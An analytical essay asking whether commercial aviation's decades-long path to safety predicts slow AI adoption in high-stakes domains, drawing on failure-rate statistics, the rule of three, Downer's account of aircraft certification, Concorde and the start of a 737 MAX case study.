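# Whether aviation's slow path to reliability predicts the pace of AI in consequential domains

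## The inference from aviation to AI

Commercial aviation slowly became one of the safest forms of transport. The Wright brothers made the first powered flights in 1903 and had the first accident the same day. The first death followed in 1908. In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2024), James Higgins, who studies air safety at the University of North Dakota, counts more than 89,000 accidents since then and about 185,000 deaths in civil aviation. He put the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline below 1 in 98 million, though he wrote a few months before the fatal airliner collision in Washington in January 2025. Much of the improvement came from fixing problems after they had caused accidents. For example, the industry fitted warning alarms after pilots had accidents because they forgot to lower the landing gear.

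Some optimists about artificial intelligence expect a similarly slow path wherever mistakes are serious. Hospitals, courts and banks would adopt AI gradually as trust grew, and institutions would have time to adapt. Critics answer that aviation is an unusual industry to generalise from. The disagreement matters for lawmakers, because a legislature that expects AI to take thirty years to reach the courtroom can wait and learn before it writes rules. If AI gets there in three years, those rules will probably come after it has already done harm.

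The argument depends on four terms. A consequential domain is an area of use where an error can cause the loss of life, liberty, health, livelihood or large sums of money. Reliability is how rarely a system fails in actual use, stated as failures per hour, mile or decision. Assurance is the evidence that a system is safe enough, together with the standard that evidence must meet before or during use. Exposure is the amount of real use in which failures could appear. A system may be very reliable for years before anyone has the evidence to show it.

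### The argument in four steps

In its strong form the inference runs like this:

1. Where errors are costly, people demand high reliability before they will depend on a system.
2. High reliability comes only from long experience of real use.
3. That experience takes decades to gather.
4. So AI will spread slowly wherever errors are costly.

This version of the argument is a deliberately strong reconstruction. The closest published argument is in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay is based mainly on a general account of how technologies spread. It uses aviation only as a supporting example, chiefly of an industry whose regulators have held AI to existing safety standards.

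Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, split that process into stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows. They find a "speed limit" at every stage, something outside the technology that slows its development, adoption or spread. They argue that because benefits and harms come from use, AI will change society at the pace of the slow later stages, however fast invention goes.

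Narayanan and Kapoor stress that safety limits how fast AI spreads in consequential domains, because testers cannot foresee every condition a complex model will meet in use. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but badly on hospital wards. Regulators add further demands, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act. After surveying about 50 uses of predictive software, most of which still run on decades-old statistical methods, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks."

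They also describe a feedback loop that is slow where errors have serious consequences. Developers improve a product by putting it to use and learning from what goes wrong, but in these domains they can widen its use only a little at a time, which they say is why driverless cars took more than two decades. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote that learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing. Even where safety matters less, organisations need time to adapt. Electric dynamos were in service for nearly 40 years before they showed up clearly in productivity figures, because the gains came only once owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and reorganised the work.

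Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is more qualified than the four steps. They describe what they take to be the median outcome and attach no probabilities. They leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, which is a large omission from any claim about domains where errors kill. They also don't treat slowness as inevitable, and write that governments can and must regulate AI where it enters new consequential uses. As an example they cite the trading curbs that followed the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading may have played a part. Those curbs came after the technology was already in use, which fits poorly with the idea that the risk of serious errors delays adoption.

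### Prediction and advice

Higgins recommends that AI follow aviation's path, which is different from predicting that it will. In 1997 airlines, labour groups and government bodies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which agreed that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their data. Analysts now search flight recordings for early signs of trouble, such as runway approaches that are getting too fast, and staff can file anonymous reports without fear of punishment. Higgins writes that AI companies mostly work on safety separately and after something has gone wrong, much as early aviation firms did. Higgins would like them to set up a similar body, with a button in every AI product for reporting dangerous results to it.

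*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also recommends aviation's documentation requirements and third-party checks as a model for AI, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws on aviation oversight to set ambitious but realistic expectations for auditing AI developers. None of this is evidence that AI will follow aviation's path. If anything, it suggests that AI may not, since nobody would need to urge AI companies to pool their safety data if they were bound to do it anyway.

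Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), calls the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction" and adds that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to AI systems. A reader can agree that many of these limits should be external and still doubt that they are.

### Why aviation may be a special case

Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, so a regulator can know each company well, and when one aircraft has a fault, the regulator can check every other aircraft of the same type. The most capable AI models also come from a few developers, which somewhat weakens the contrast with aviation. But many other firms build products on those models, and anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. Any discipline that comes from watching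 two manufacturers closely will therefore not reach most of the people who put AI to use.

Aviation also has strong regulators, and companies with good reason to cooperate with them. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists advance approval of new design elements, simulator and flight tests with human operators, mandatory accident reporting, large government research programmes and occasional criminal charges. It attributes airlines' exceptional safety record partly to the close match between the industry's interests and the public's. A footnote adds that other forms of aviation have much weaker safety records. Private flying involves the same physics as airline flying and a good part of the same engineering, so the institutions around airlines must account for much of the difference.

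Those institutions did not always exist. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list early twentieth-century aviation, alongside steamboats, mining and meatpacking, among the industries in which companies competed by cutting corners on safety. They argue that companies did this because other people bore the consequences of accidents, and stopped once regulation made the companies bear them. Their account is encouraging about regulation, but it also implies that governments had to make airlines cautious, so today's airlines are not evidence that an industry without such regulation will be cautious too.

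Aviation's failures are also impossible to overlook, because a crash kills many people at once and in public. It also leaves wreckage to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute whether recommendation algorithms caused the many harms attributed to them. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport in this respect and others to resemble social media. That concession matters a great deal for the four-step argument, because some AI failures may go unnoticed. An applicant wrongly refused a loan, for example, may never learn that software had a part in the decision.

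Most other domains accept much weaker assurance than aviation, whose rules allow a safety-critical function such as flight control a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, examined the rules for AI in the European Union, China and the United States and found that no major framework states an acceptable failure rate or a method for checking one. Citing legal scholarship, they add that providers under the EU's AI Act largely certify themselves. Better drafting would not remove the underlying difficulty. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy, and that AI capabilities change too quickly for an audit before release to keep up. *Catastrophic Liability* adds that AI, unlike aviation software,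 may gain capabilities its makers did not foresee or be used in ways they did not plan for.

Unlike these objections, the reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) does not discuss aviation. It grants that institutions absorb technology slowly, but takes this as a fact about institutions that reveals little about AI. Its strongest objection is to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a system must prove reliable in less critical work long before anyone gives it access to consequential decisions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that AI already has such access, since the US armed forces use it widely and the Pentagon has asked the developer Anthropic for unrestricted use of its most advanced model for "all lawful purposes". It adds that competing companies have a motive to keep building models that make errors if doing so lets them move faster.

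The military example counts against the four-step version, which makes no exception for military AI, but not against Narayanan and Kapoor, who set military AI aside. Better evidence for civilian life comes from *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress. It argues that the boldest users set the speed of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most careful. A hospital that buys a prediction tool holds meetings, signs a contract and trains its staff, while a doctor can start using a chatbot without any of this. The piece cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

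Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that deployment is not the same as diffusion, which depends on how much people use a tool and for what. They point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI, but often for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. The two sides are partly measuring different things, and the surveys are old for this field. Still, the AI Futures Project has found a real gap in the argument. The safety limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe mostly govern what an institution buys and approves. They do much less to restrict an advisory system, one that recommends while a human decides, when the human opens it in a browser.

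Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that their case for slow diffusion covers economic effects but not misuse, because an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption.

### How long proof takes

The claim that experience takes decades rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, with each failure independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n hours is then e^(−λn). This chance falls as λ rises, so an observer who sees no failures can rule out values of λ that would make such a record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n hours without a failure is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

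Turned around, the rule gives the exposure that a given standard requires:

*required exposure = 3 ÷ target failure rate*

*calendar time = required exposure ÷ exposure per year*

A system needs 3 billion hours of operation without a failure to show, from that record alone, that it meets aviation's figure of one failure per billion hours. A fleet that flies 75 million hours a year takes 40 years to accumulate them. Software held to only one failure per 100,000 hours needs 300,000 hours. If people use it for a million hours a day, it reaches that total in about seven hours.

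Two things differ between these examples, the standard and the amount of use, and it helps to vary them separately.

| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time at 75 million hours a year | Time at 1 million hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 40 years | about 8 years |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | about a day and a half | about 7 hours |

Forty years is about 50,000 times as long as seven hours. The software's heavier use accounts for a factof about five, and its laxer standard accounts for a factor of 10,000. Aviation therefore took decades mostly because its standard was extraordinarily strict, and a domain with a laxer standard will need far less time, whatever the technology. Growth in use also shortens the time needed. A fleet that began at 75 million hours a year and doubled its flying every year would pass a total of 3 billion hours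 in its sixth year.

A single failure during the count raises the rule's bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which increases the time the fleet needs from 40 years to 63. A system that only just meets its target should produce about three failures over the required exposure, so it will nearly always fail the test. To have a good chance of a clean record, a system must be much better than the standard requires. At a tenth of the permitted failure rate, the chance is about 74%.

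All this rests on three assumptions, and AI strains each of them.

- **People notice the failures.** If users catch and report only one failure in ten, 300,000 apparently clean hours support a rate of one per 10,000 hours rather than one per 100,000.
- **The use is representative.** Hours spent on easy cases give little information about hard ones, and a million people who put much the same question to a chatbot have tested it far less than a million hours would suggest.
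- **The system does not change.** Strictly, every new version sets the count back to zero. When the target needs seven hours of use, this hardly matters. When it needs eight years, a developer who replaces the model every few months will never finish.

A new airliner also has no record of its own when it enters service. The sociologist John Downer argues that manufacturers address this by keeping designs nearly unchanged, so that experience with older aircraft still applies to new ones.

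There may be faster ways to establish reliability. Levy and Perl propose that an authority set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it covers, and that testers then estimate the failure rate by feeding the system many slightly altered inputs. On small neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, where the exact answer can be computed, the estimates came within 1% of it and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. If such tests could replace years of service, the claim that reliability comes only from real use would be wrong. But they measure how a system responds to small random disturbances around known inputs. A long service record is valuable mainly because it includes situations that nobody thought to test, and these tests cannot supply them.

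The AI Futures Project challenges the same claim by pointing to how quickly people learn. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so there is no reason in principle why a machine should need decades if it can learn from less data. That seems right, but under the rule of three, an observer must see the same amount of use before believing in a given failure rate, however quickly the system learned. Teenagers get their licences because society does not hold them to anything close to aviation's standard.

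### Three meanings of "timeline"

People who argue about how long AI will take often mean different things: the time until many people use a system, until it rarely fails, or until people are willing to depend on it. These can happen in different orders, but the four-step argument assumes that reliability comes first, then trust, then wide use.

By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market generative AI product, 40% of US adults had used the technology, although Narayanan and Kapoor stress that this came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Reliability did not keep pace with adoption. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. Across two years of releases, accuracy rose a good deal, but reliability, measured partly by whether an agent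 gives the same result twice, improved only slightly. Trust did not closely follow either accuracy or reliability. In July 2025, after an untested update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owners withdrew it briefly, and the AI Futures Project observes that millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions.

Aviation did not follow the assumed order either. Airlines had been carrying large numbers of passengers for decades when the Commercial Aviation Safety Team began its work in 1997, and the industry learned from accidents on those flights. The four steps are therefore in tension. If high reliability comes only from long real use, people have to use the system while it is still unreliable, so serious errors cannot be enough to keep use low. A regulator, an insurer, a court or wary customers have to limit exposure while the record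 builds up. Where none of them does, a technology can spread widely long before it is reliable.

### Five questions for any domain

How far a domain will resemble aviation depends on the answers to five questions.

1. **Who must approve use, and on what evidence?** A numerical standard that an outside body checks can hold a technology back for decades. A general duty to be safe, which the developer certifies for itself, may hold it back for an afternoon.
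2. **How fast does exposure grow?** Fast growth shortens the time to proof, but it also means that more people meet the failures before anyone has understood them.
3. **Do people see failures and trace them to the system?** Without this, a clean record may only mean that nobody was looking.
4. **Does the design stay stable?** Past experience carries over to a new version only so far as the new version resembles the old.
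5. **Who bears the losses?** A company that pays for its system's errors has its own reasons to go slowly. One whose errors fall on patients, defendants or claimants has fewer, unless a court or a regulator supplies them.

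## How jet airliners became reliable

### The accident record

Commercial aviation is often said to have had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, or about one for every million miles flown. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, gives only 24, but the rate is better supported than the count. Official US figures for the second half of 1929, reported by Time magazine, imply one fatal accident per 1.06 million miles on scheduled services. They imply one per 370,000 miles on sightseeing trips and other casual flights, so scheduled airlines were already almost three times as safe as the rest of civil flying.

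The table shows how far US airlines have flown per fatal accident since then. The 1934 figure comes from Time's account of that year's official report, and the later ones from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*.

| Period | Miles flown per fatal accident |
|---|---|
| July–December 1929 | 1.06 million |
| 1934 | about 5 million |
| 1960 | 66 million |
| 1970 | 336 million |
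| 1990–1999 | 1.7 billion |
| 2002–2010 | 4.7 billion |

The last two rows cover several years because accidents had become so rare that one year's rate means little. The final row starts in 2002 because the total for 2001 includes the hijacked flights of 11 September. Rates per mile make modern airlines look somewhat better by comparison, since jets fly further per flight than older aircraft did and many accidents happen on or near the runway.

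Counting by flight avoids that problem. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights worldwide in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. In 2025, eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights killed 394 people on board. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which leaves out propeller aircraft and jets built in Russia and China, lists 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures since 1959, with 31 of the accidents in the last ten years.

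Even here the count depends on which accidents people include. In June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed after take-off, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. IATA counts the crash, but Boeing and Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) leave it out because nobody had officially classified its cause when they published. Airbus gives a rate of 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights for 2025, which would be 0.11 with the Air India crash.

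Airbus also sorts jets into four generations by their cockpit and control technology. Averaged over ten years, the fatal accident rate was 2.45 per million flights for the earliest jets when they last flew in large numbers, and 1.11 for the second generation. In 2025 it was 0.14 for the third generation and 0.04 for the fourth. Airbus credits much of this improvement to new technology, along with regulation, training and safety culture. It has a commercial interest in crediting technology, since its own aircraft make 79% of fourth-generation flights. Newer aircraft also tend to fly in a safer period and for richer airlines, which may explain part of the difference. The operator also matters a great deal. IATA reports that in 2021–2025 African airlines had 5.37 accidents of all kinds per million jet flights and North Asian airlines had 0.14, although manufacturers sell the same types to both.

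### Passengers came before safety

Airlines carried passengers throughout this period. In 1959, according to Time, nine crashes of scheduled US passenger planes killed a record 294 people, and the death rate per passenger-mile almost doubled from the year before. In 1960, US airlines had 17 fatal accidents that killed 499 people. Jet traffic still grew, from 1.8 million flights in 1965 to 8.3 million in 1975, by Airbus's count.

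Passengers in 1960 accepted about 70 times as many fatal accidents per mile as passengers in 2002–2010. This is evidence against the first step of the optimistic inference, that people demand high reliability before they will depend on a system. Those in 1960 apparently demanded less, perhaps only that flying be worth the risk and safer than it used to be.

Aviation could start out dangerous, but it probably could not have grown to its present size without becoming much safer. If today's jets crashed as often as the first generation did, the 35.2 million flights that Airbus counts for 2025 would have produced about 86 fatal crashes, or one every four days. Passengers and governments would probably not have tolerated that. For AI, this supports a forecast of slow growth only where total harm rises visibly with use and somebody reacts to it. Eighty-six crashes a year would be front-page news,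 but as many deaths as those crashes would cause, spread among hospital patients, might never be counted.

Aviation took decades to become extraordinarily safe, but at times it needed only a few years to become several times safer, at least while accidents were common and there was plenty to learn from them. US airlines flew about five times as far per fatal accident in 1934 as in 1929, and improved fivefold again during the 1960s. The newspaper article *One Accident* reprinted figures from Britain's Air Ministry of 357,000 miles per accident causing death or injury for 1919–1924 and 1,279,000 for the next five years.

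### Why tests cannot establish one failure in a billion hours

A regulator has to decide whether a new airliner is safe before it has any service record of its own. In the United States, each new design needs type certification, or approval to carry passengers, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) asks how the FAA can know that a design is safe without that record.

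The standard of one failure per billion hours applies to each safety-critical system, not to the whole aircraft. Boeing counted three fatal accidents in 78.3 million flight-hours in 2025, or one per 26 million hours, which is a far higher rate than one per billion. But aircraft rarely crash because a system was less reliable than its makers calculated.

Running the system on a test bench is not a practical way to check the figure. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and by the rule of three, the test would have to run three times that long without a failure. Running many copies side by side would shorten the test, but it would still take too long.

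Engineers therefore rely on redundancy, which means fitting spare components so that the aircraft can survive the loss of one. Redundancy also makes the arithmetic much easier. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails independently with probability *p* in any hour. The chance that both fail in the same hour is

*p* × *p* = *p*²

For *p*² to be one in a billion, *p* has to be only about one in 31,600. By the rule of three, a laboratory needs about 95,000 failure-free hours to support that. Testing for one in a billion directly is impossible, but 100 computers running day and night would complete these hours in 40 days.

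However, the calculation assumes that the two computers fail independently. If one in every thousand failures had a cause that disabled both at once, such as an error in shared software, the pair would fail together about once every 32 million hours, more than 30 times the permitted rate. The laboratory would have to watch thousands of computers fail to detect so small a share of common failures. Downer's own examples are physical. Birds fly in flocks, so when a bird hits one engine, more may well be near the other, and an engine that explodes can damage the rest of the aircraft.

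Testers also can't be sure that a test resembles real flying in every way that matters, which Downer calls the problem of relevance. To check that an engine can withstand bird strikes, they run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds, because frozen and thawed ones lose moisture. Even so, experts have argued for years about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them.

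Downer accepts that imperfect tests are good enough for most engineering, where, in a line he quotes from the historian Edward Constant, "most of our stuff works most of the time." He doesn't accept that they are good enough for the level of reliability aviation requires. A 1% chance that a test misses something important hardly matters to someone who wants a kettle to last five years. But when the claimed failure rate is one in a billion, that doubt about the test is vastly larger than the risk it is supposed to measure.

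### Why the predictions come true anyway

Approved airliners have nearly always turned out to be extremely reliable, although this reasoning implies that the FAA's approvals should be little better than guesses. Downer says their service records have confirmed even the official figures, because airlines buy thousands of nearly identical aircraft and often fly them for more than 20 hours a day. That slightly overstates the evidence, since Boeing counts 1.97 billion flight-hours for the entire jet fleet since 1959, less than the 3 billion that the rule of three requires for a single design. The records do show that serious failures are very rare and that the FAA has seldom been badly wrong.

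Downer argues that regulators judge a new aircraft by how earlier ones have performed and do not really depend on tests and calculations, whatever the paperwork suggests. Once they are satisfied that the changes in the new aircraft will do no harm, they assume it will be about as reliable as the earlier ones. He describes the process as "actuarial more than it is predictive." An insurer does much the same when it prices a new driver's policy from the records of similar drivers.

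Jet airliners became reliable because of three things that support one another. Airlines build up service experience, the record of how aircraft and their predecessors behave in use, which over millions of flights includes rare combinations of events that no tester thought of. Investigators trace each failure to its cause and manufacturers correct the design, a cycle that Downer, borrowing from Constant, calls recursive practice. Manufacturers also change as little as they can from one model to the next, and this design stability keeps the record and the corrections useful. Most lessons from accidents are very specific, such as how metal fatigues around a particular pattern of rivets in salty air, so a radically new design would make many of them worthless.

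A regulator can predict that a new aircraft will be reliable knowing only that its design is close to that of an earlier aircraft with a good record. For aircraft to become more reliable than before, the industry also has to keep investigating failures and correcting their causes.

#### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how a test can mislead. After two Comets were lost in the early 1950s, investigators found that the cabin had failed from metal fatigue, as repeated pressurisation opened cracks at the corners of its rectangular windows. De Havilland had tested a cabin for fatigue, but had first subjected it to unusually high pressure, which strengthened the metal around the corners. The test cabin therefore lasted much longer than cabins in service.

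Downer traces the rounded windows on today's airliners to these accidents. Other manufacturers could use the lesson because they were also building pressurised metal tubes. If every company had built a different kind of aircraft, the others would have learned much less from de Havilland's accidents.

#### Fly-by-wire and composites

Two newer technologies show how reluctant the industry is to change. With fly-by-wire, computers send the pilot's commands to the control surfaces as electrical signals, replacing heavy mechanical linkages. Composites, such as plastic reinforced with carbon fibre, replace metal. Both save weight and therefore fuel, which gave airlines good reason to want them, but manufacturers waited until air forces had used both for decades. Downer calls military flying an unofficial test programme for civil aviation, because air forces accept far less reliable aircraft in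 return for small advantages in combat.

Airlines could be cautious partly because military pilots took the early risks of flying jets. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that systems prove reliable in less critical work before they are used in critical work, except that the military flying was itself dangerous.

Caution also delayed safety improvements. Airbus dates its fourth generation from 1988, when the fly-by-wire A320 entered service. Computers in these aircraft stop the pilot from doing things like flying so slowly that the wings lose lift. Airbus' *Accident Rates* puts fatal accidents from loss of control 91% lower in this generation than in the one before, over more than 293 million flights. The comparison has the weaknesses already described, but even a much smaller benefit would mean that some passengers died while the industry waited. It is impossible to know whether an earlier,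 less mature version would have saved them.

Composites also expose a weak point in Downer's argument. Slayton and Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regard the switch to composites as a radical innovation. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative the engineers are. He may be right, but he offers no way to measure how much change is too much, which makes it easy to describe any successful aircraft as a small step and any failure as a large one. The same vagueness is a practical problem for regulators, as Boeing showed when it presented the 737 MAX as a modest update of an old design.

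Regulators can sometimes approve a new technology in stages, as they did with automatic landing, which they allowed in progressively worse visibility.

#### Concorde

Concorde departed most clearly from the stable design of earlier airliners. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice the speed of other airliners, so it needed an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that tilted down to let the pilots see the runway. It entered service in 1976 and had no fatal accident until July 2000, when an Air France Concorde crashed on take-off from Paris.

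Concorde flew for 24 years without a fatal accident, but only 14 of the planes ever entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in all. By the rule of three, that many flights without a fatal accident shows only that the fatal accident rate is probably below one in 17,000 flights. Ordinary jets of its generation had about 1.1 fatal accidents per million flights. Showing that Concorde was as safe would have required 2.7 million flights without a fatal accident, or more than 1,400 years at the rate Concordes flew.

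Concorde's one crash in 50,000 flights is a rate of 20 per million, and Downer concludes that the aircraft was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. A single crash gives only a rough estimate, though. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 110 per million, and the low end is better than the average for ordinary jets of its generation. The engine layout is stronger evidence against the design. Concorde's engines sat in pairs in shared housings, which the rules forbid on other airliners, and Downer notes that this contributed to the accident. The Soviet equivalent, the Tupolev Tu-144, did worse, with two crashes in its lifetime and only 55 passenger flights.

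Downer thinks regulators should have refused to approve Concorde, and suspects they would have if the British and French governments had not invested so much in it. If he is right, Concorde is evidence about institutions as well as engineering, because government interests swayed even aviation's strict regulators.

### How accidents become changes

Learning from a crash requires someone to find out why it happened, tell everyone who flies the same type of aircraft, and make them fix the problem. Aviation took most of a century to build the institutions that do this, and often acted only after people had died. AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* calls this pattern a "tombstone mentality" and describes the FAA as one of its results.

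Britain appointed an inspector of accidents in 1915, and in the United States the Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the Department of Commerce the task of investigating crashes. But according to Johnson, in a history held in NASA's archive, the department's Aeronautics Branch made it a policy to keep its findings secret. This seriously hindered learning from crashes, and the public noticed the secrecy in 1931, when a crash killed the famous football coach Knute Rockne. The department also regulated the airlines, so an honest investigation might embarrass it. Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975.

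The international rules for investigations date from 1951, when the United Nations' aviation agency adopted what is now Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under Annex 13, investigators look for causes to prevent future accidents, and leave blame to the courts. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the convention requires, and only 19% in Africa, the region with the highest accident rate. Low completion rates may be more a sign of weak institutions than a cause of crashes, but they mean that even aviation loses many of the lessons from its accidents.

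Confidential reporting began in 1976, two years after a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a good way to warn TWA's. The FAA responded by funding a national system for reporting such near misses. It asked NASA to run it, because pilots were unlikely to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences.

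Regulators also need the power to require repairs. US authorities were issuing airworthiness directives in the 1940s, and the FAA took over this power when Congress created the agency in 1958. A directive orders airlines to inspect or modify every aircraft with a particular fault, and an airline that ignores it is not allowed to fly those aircraft. In more serious cases, regulators can ground a whole fleet. After the Paris crash, they withdrew Concorde's certificate of airworthiness, and it did not carry passengers again for more than a year.

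Data sharing came last, when accidents had become too rare to reveal every danger. US airlines had only 34 fatal accidents in the 1990s, so safety staff had to look for hazards in the millions of flights that landed normally. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team began work in 1997, and in 2007 the FAA and the industry started a programme that combines safety data from many airlines. IATA has since set up a single collection of the safety recommendations in accident reports from around the world.

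These dates make aviation harder to use as a forecast. Flying took decades to become safe, and some of that time went into inventing institutions that a newer industry can copy. An AI company could set up confidential reporting in its first year, so reliability might come faster than it did in aviation. But if nobody sets up such institutions, AI companies may learn much less from decades of use than the airlines did.

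### What made aviation favourable

Aviation had several advantages that made all this easier, the most basic being the number of similar aircraft. Airbus counts about 31,600 jets in the world's fleet, while Boeing counts 30,660 and built almost half of them. Because so few companies make jets, one investigation can lead to repairs on thousands of aircraft.

The industry also has a financial interest in safety. Downer, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, points out that even the appearance of unreliability can be commercially disastrous for a manufacturer. This is why competing companies are willing to put off innovations that would save their customers fuel. A crash at one airline can also frighten passengers away from others, which gives companies a reason to help their rivals avoid accidents.

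Crashes are also impossible to hide, and there are few of them. Two crashes accounted for more than 77% of the deaths on board in 2025, according to IATA. Because so few crashes do so much of the harm, investigators can spend years on each one, and they have searched remote ocean floors for wreckage.

Concorde and general aviation offer a rough test of which of these advantages matters most. Concorde had powerful regulators, famous manufacturers and a widely publicized crash, but it had few aircraft and an unfamiliar design. General aviation, which is mostly private flying, has many aircraft, often built to decades-old designs, and its crashes are also hard to hide. But its pilots often fly alone, without an airline's training, maintenance staff or data analysts. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* reports one fatal general aviation accident per 139,000 flight-hours in the United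 States in 2024, with 300 deaths on board, in a year when nobody died on a scheduled US airline. Private flying is also riskier for other reasons, such as smaller aircraft and worse airfields. Still, neither stable designs without the airlines' institutions nor strong institutions with a handful of radically new aircraft produced airline safety.

### Does the achievement transfer?

Downer argues that the aviation industry learned, slowly and painfully, how to make one kind of aircraft reliable, not how to make complex technology reliable in general. In his account, anyone with a fundamentally different design would have to start almost from the beginning. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) extends the argument to other technologies whose failure would be catastrophic, including deep-sea drilling platforms and the systems behind nuclear deterrence.

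Downer's main comparison is with nuclear power. To a regulator, reactors seem very similar to airliners. Both are complex and need extreme reliability, and a government agency approves the designs of both on the basis of tests and redundancy calculations. But only about 400 commercial reactors existed in 2011, before the Fukushima accident. Downer calculates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the beginning of the nuclear age, they would have had less than a tenth of the hours needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require.

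Reactors also differ from one another much more than airliners do. They come in several basic types, each with its own generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local earthquake and flood risks. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly argued that the accidents had little relevance to other plants. Downer points out that if one plant's accident is not evidence about the others, neither is its good record. A nuclear regulator therefore has to rely on the tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do.

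Standardising reactor designs, as France largely did, helps only to a limited extent, because even 400 reactors running all year accumulate only about 3.5 million hours, which the world's jets fly in a little over two weeks. Past accidents also suggest that official risk estimates were too optimistic. Downer cites one historical estimate of a serious meltdown every 3,000 reactor-years, which would mean one every seven or eight years for 400 reactors.

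The best reply to Downer is that other industries have already copied parts of aviation's system. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry set up a body to share operating experience. British railways began a confidential reporting scheme in 1996, and in 2000 the US Department of Veterans Affairs asked NASA to help it build one for its hospitals. None of these organisations needed thousands of identical machines to benefit from hearing about mistakes. For example, a nurse who almost gives a patient the wrong drug because two bottles look alike has found a problem that other hospitals probably share.

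This reply is right about improving safety, and Downer partly concedes the point, since he agrees that nuclear engineers learn general lessons from accidents. It is much weaker on proving safety, because a reporting scheme can make a hospital or a power station safer without showing how safe it is. A rise in reports may mean that people trust the scheme or that more is going wrong. A regulator who has to approve a new system in advance still needs a long record of something similar or tests that can substitute for one.

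How much that matters depends on how reliable a system must be. Downer's argument concerns failure rates too low for any practical test to measure, and most consequential domains don't require rates nearly that low. If a court or a bank would accept one serious error in 10,000 decisions, testers could check that a system met this standard by running it on about 30,000 representative cases and finding no serious errors. They would need to know the right answer in each case, and the system could not change afterwards.

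## The Boeing 737 MAX

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA, one of the world's most experienced aviation regulators, had approved the MAX, the latest version of an airliner it first certified in 1967. If strong regulators and visible deaths force companies to be cautious, the MAX should have been among the products least likely to fail for an avoidable reason. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

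### What MCAS did

Boeing developed the MAX under pressure from Airbus, which was about to sell a more efficient rival, the A320neo. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

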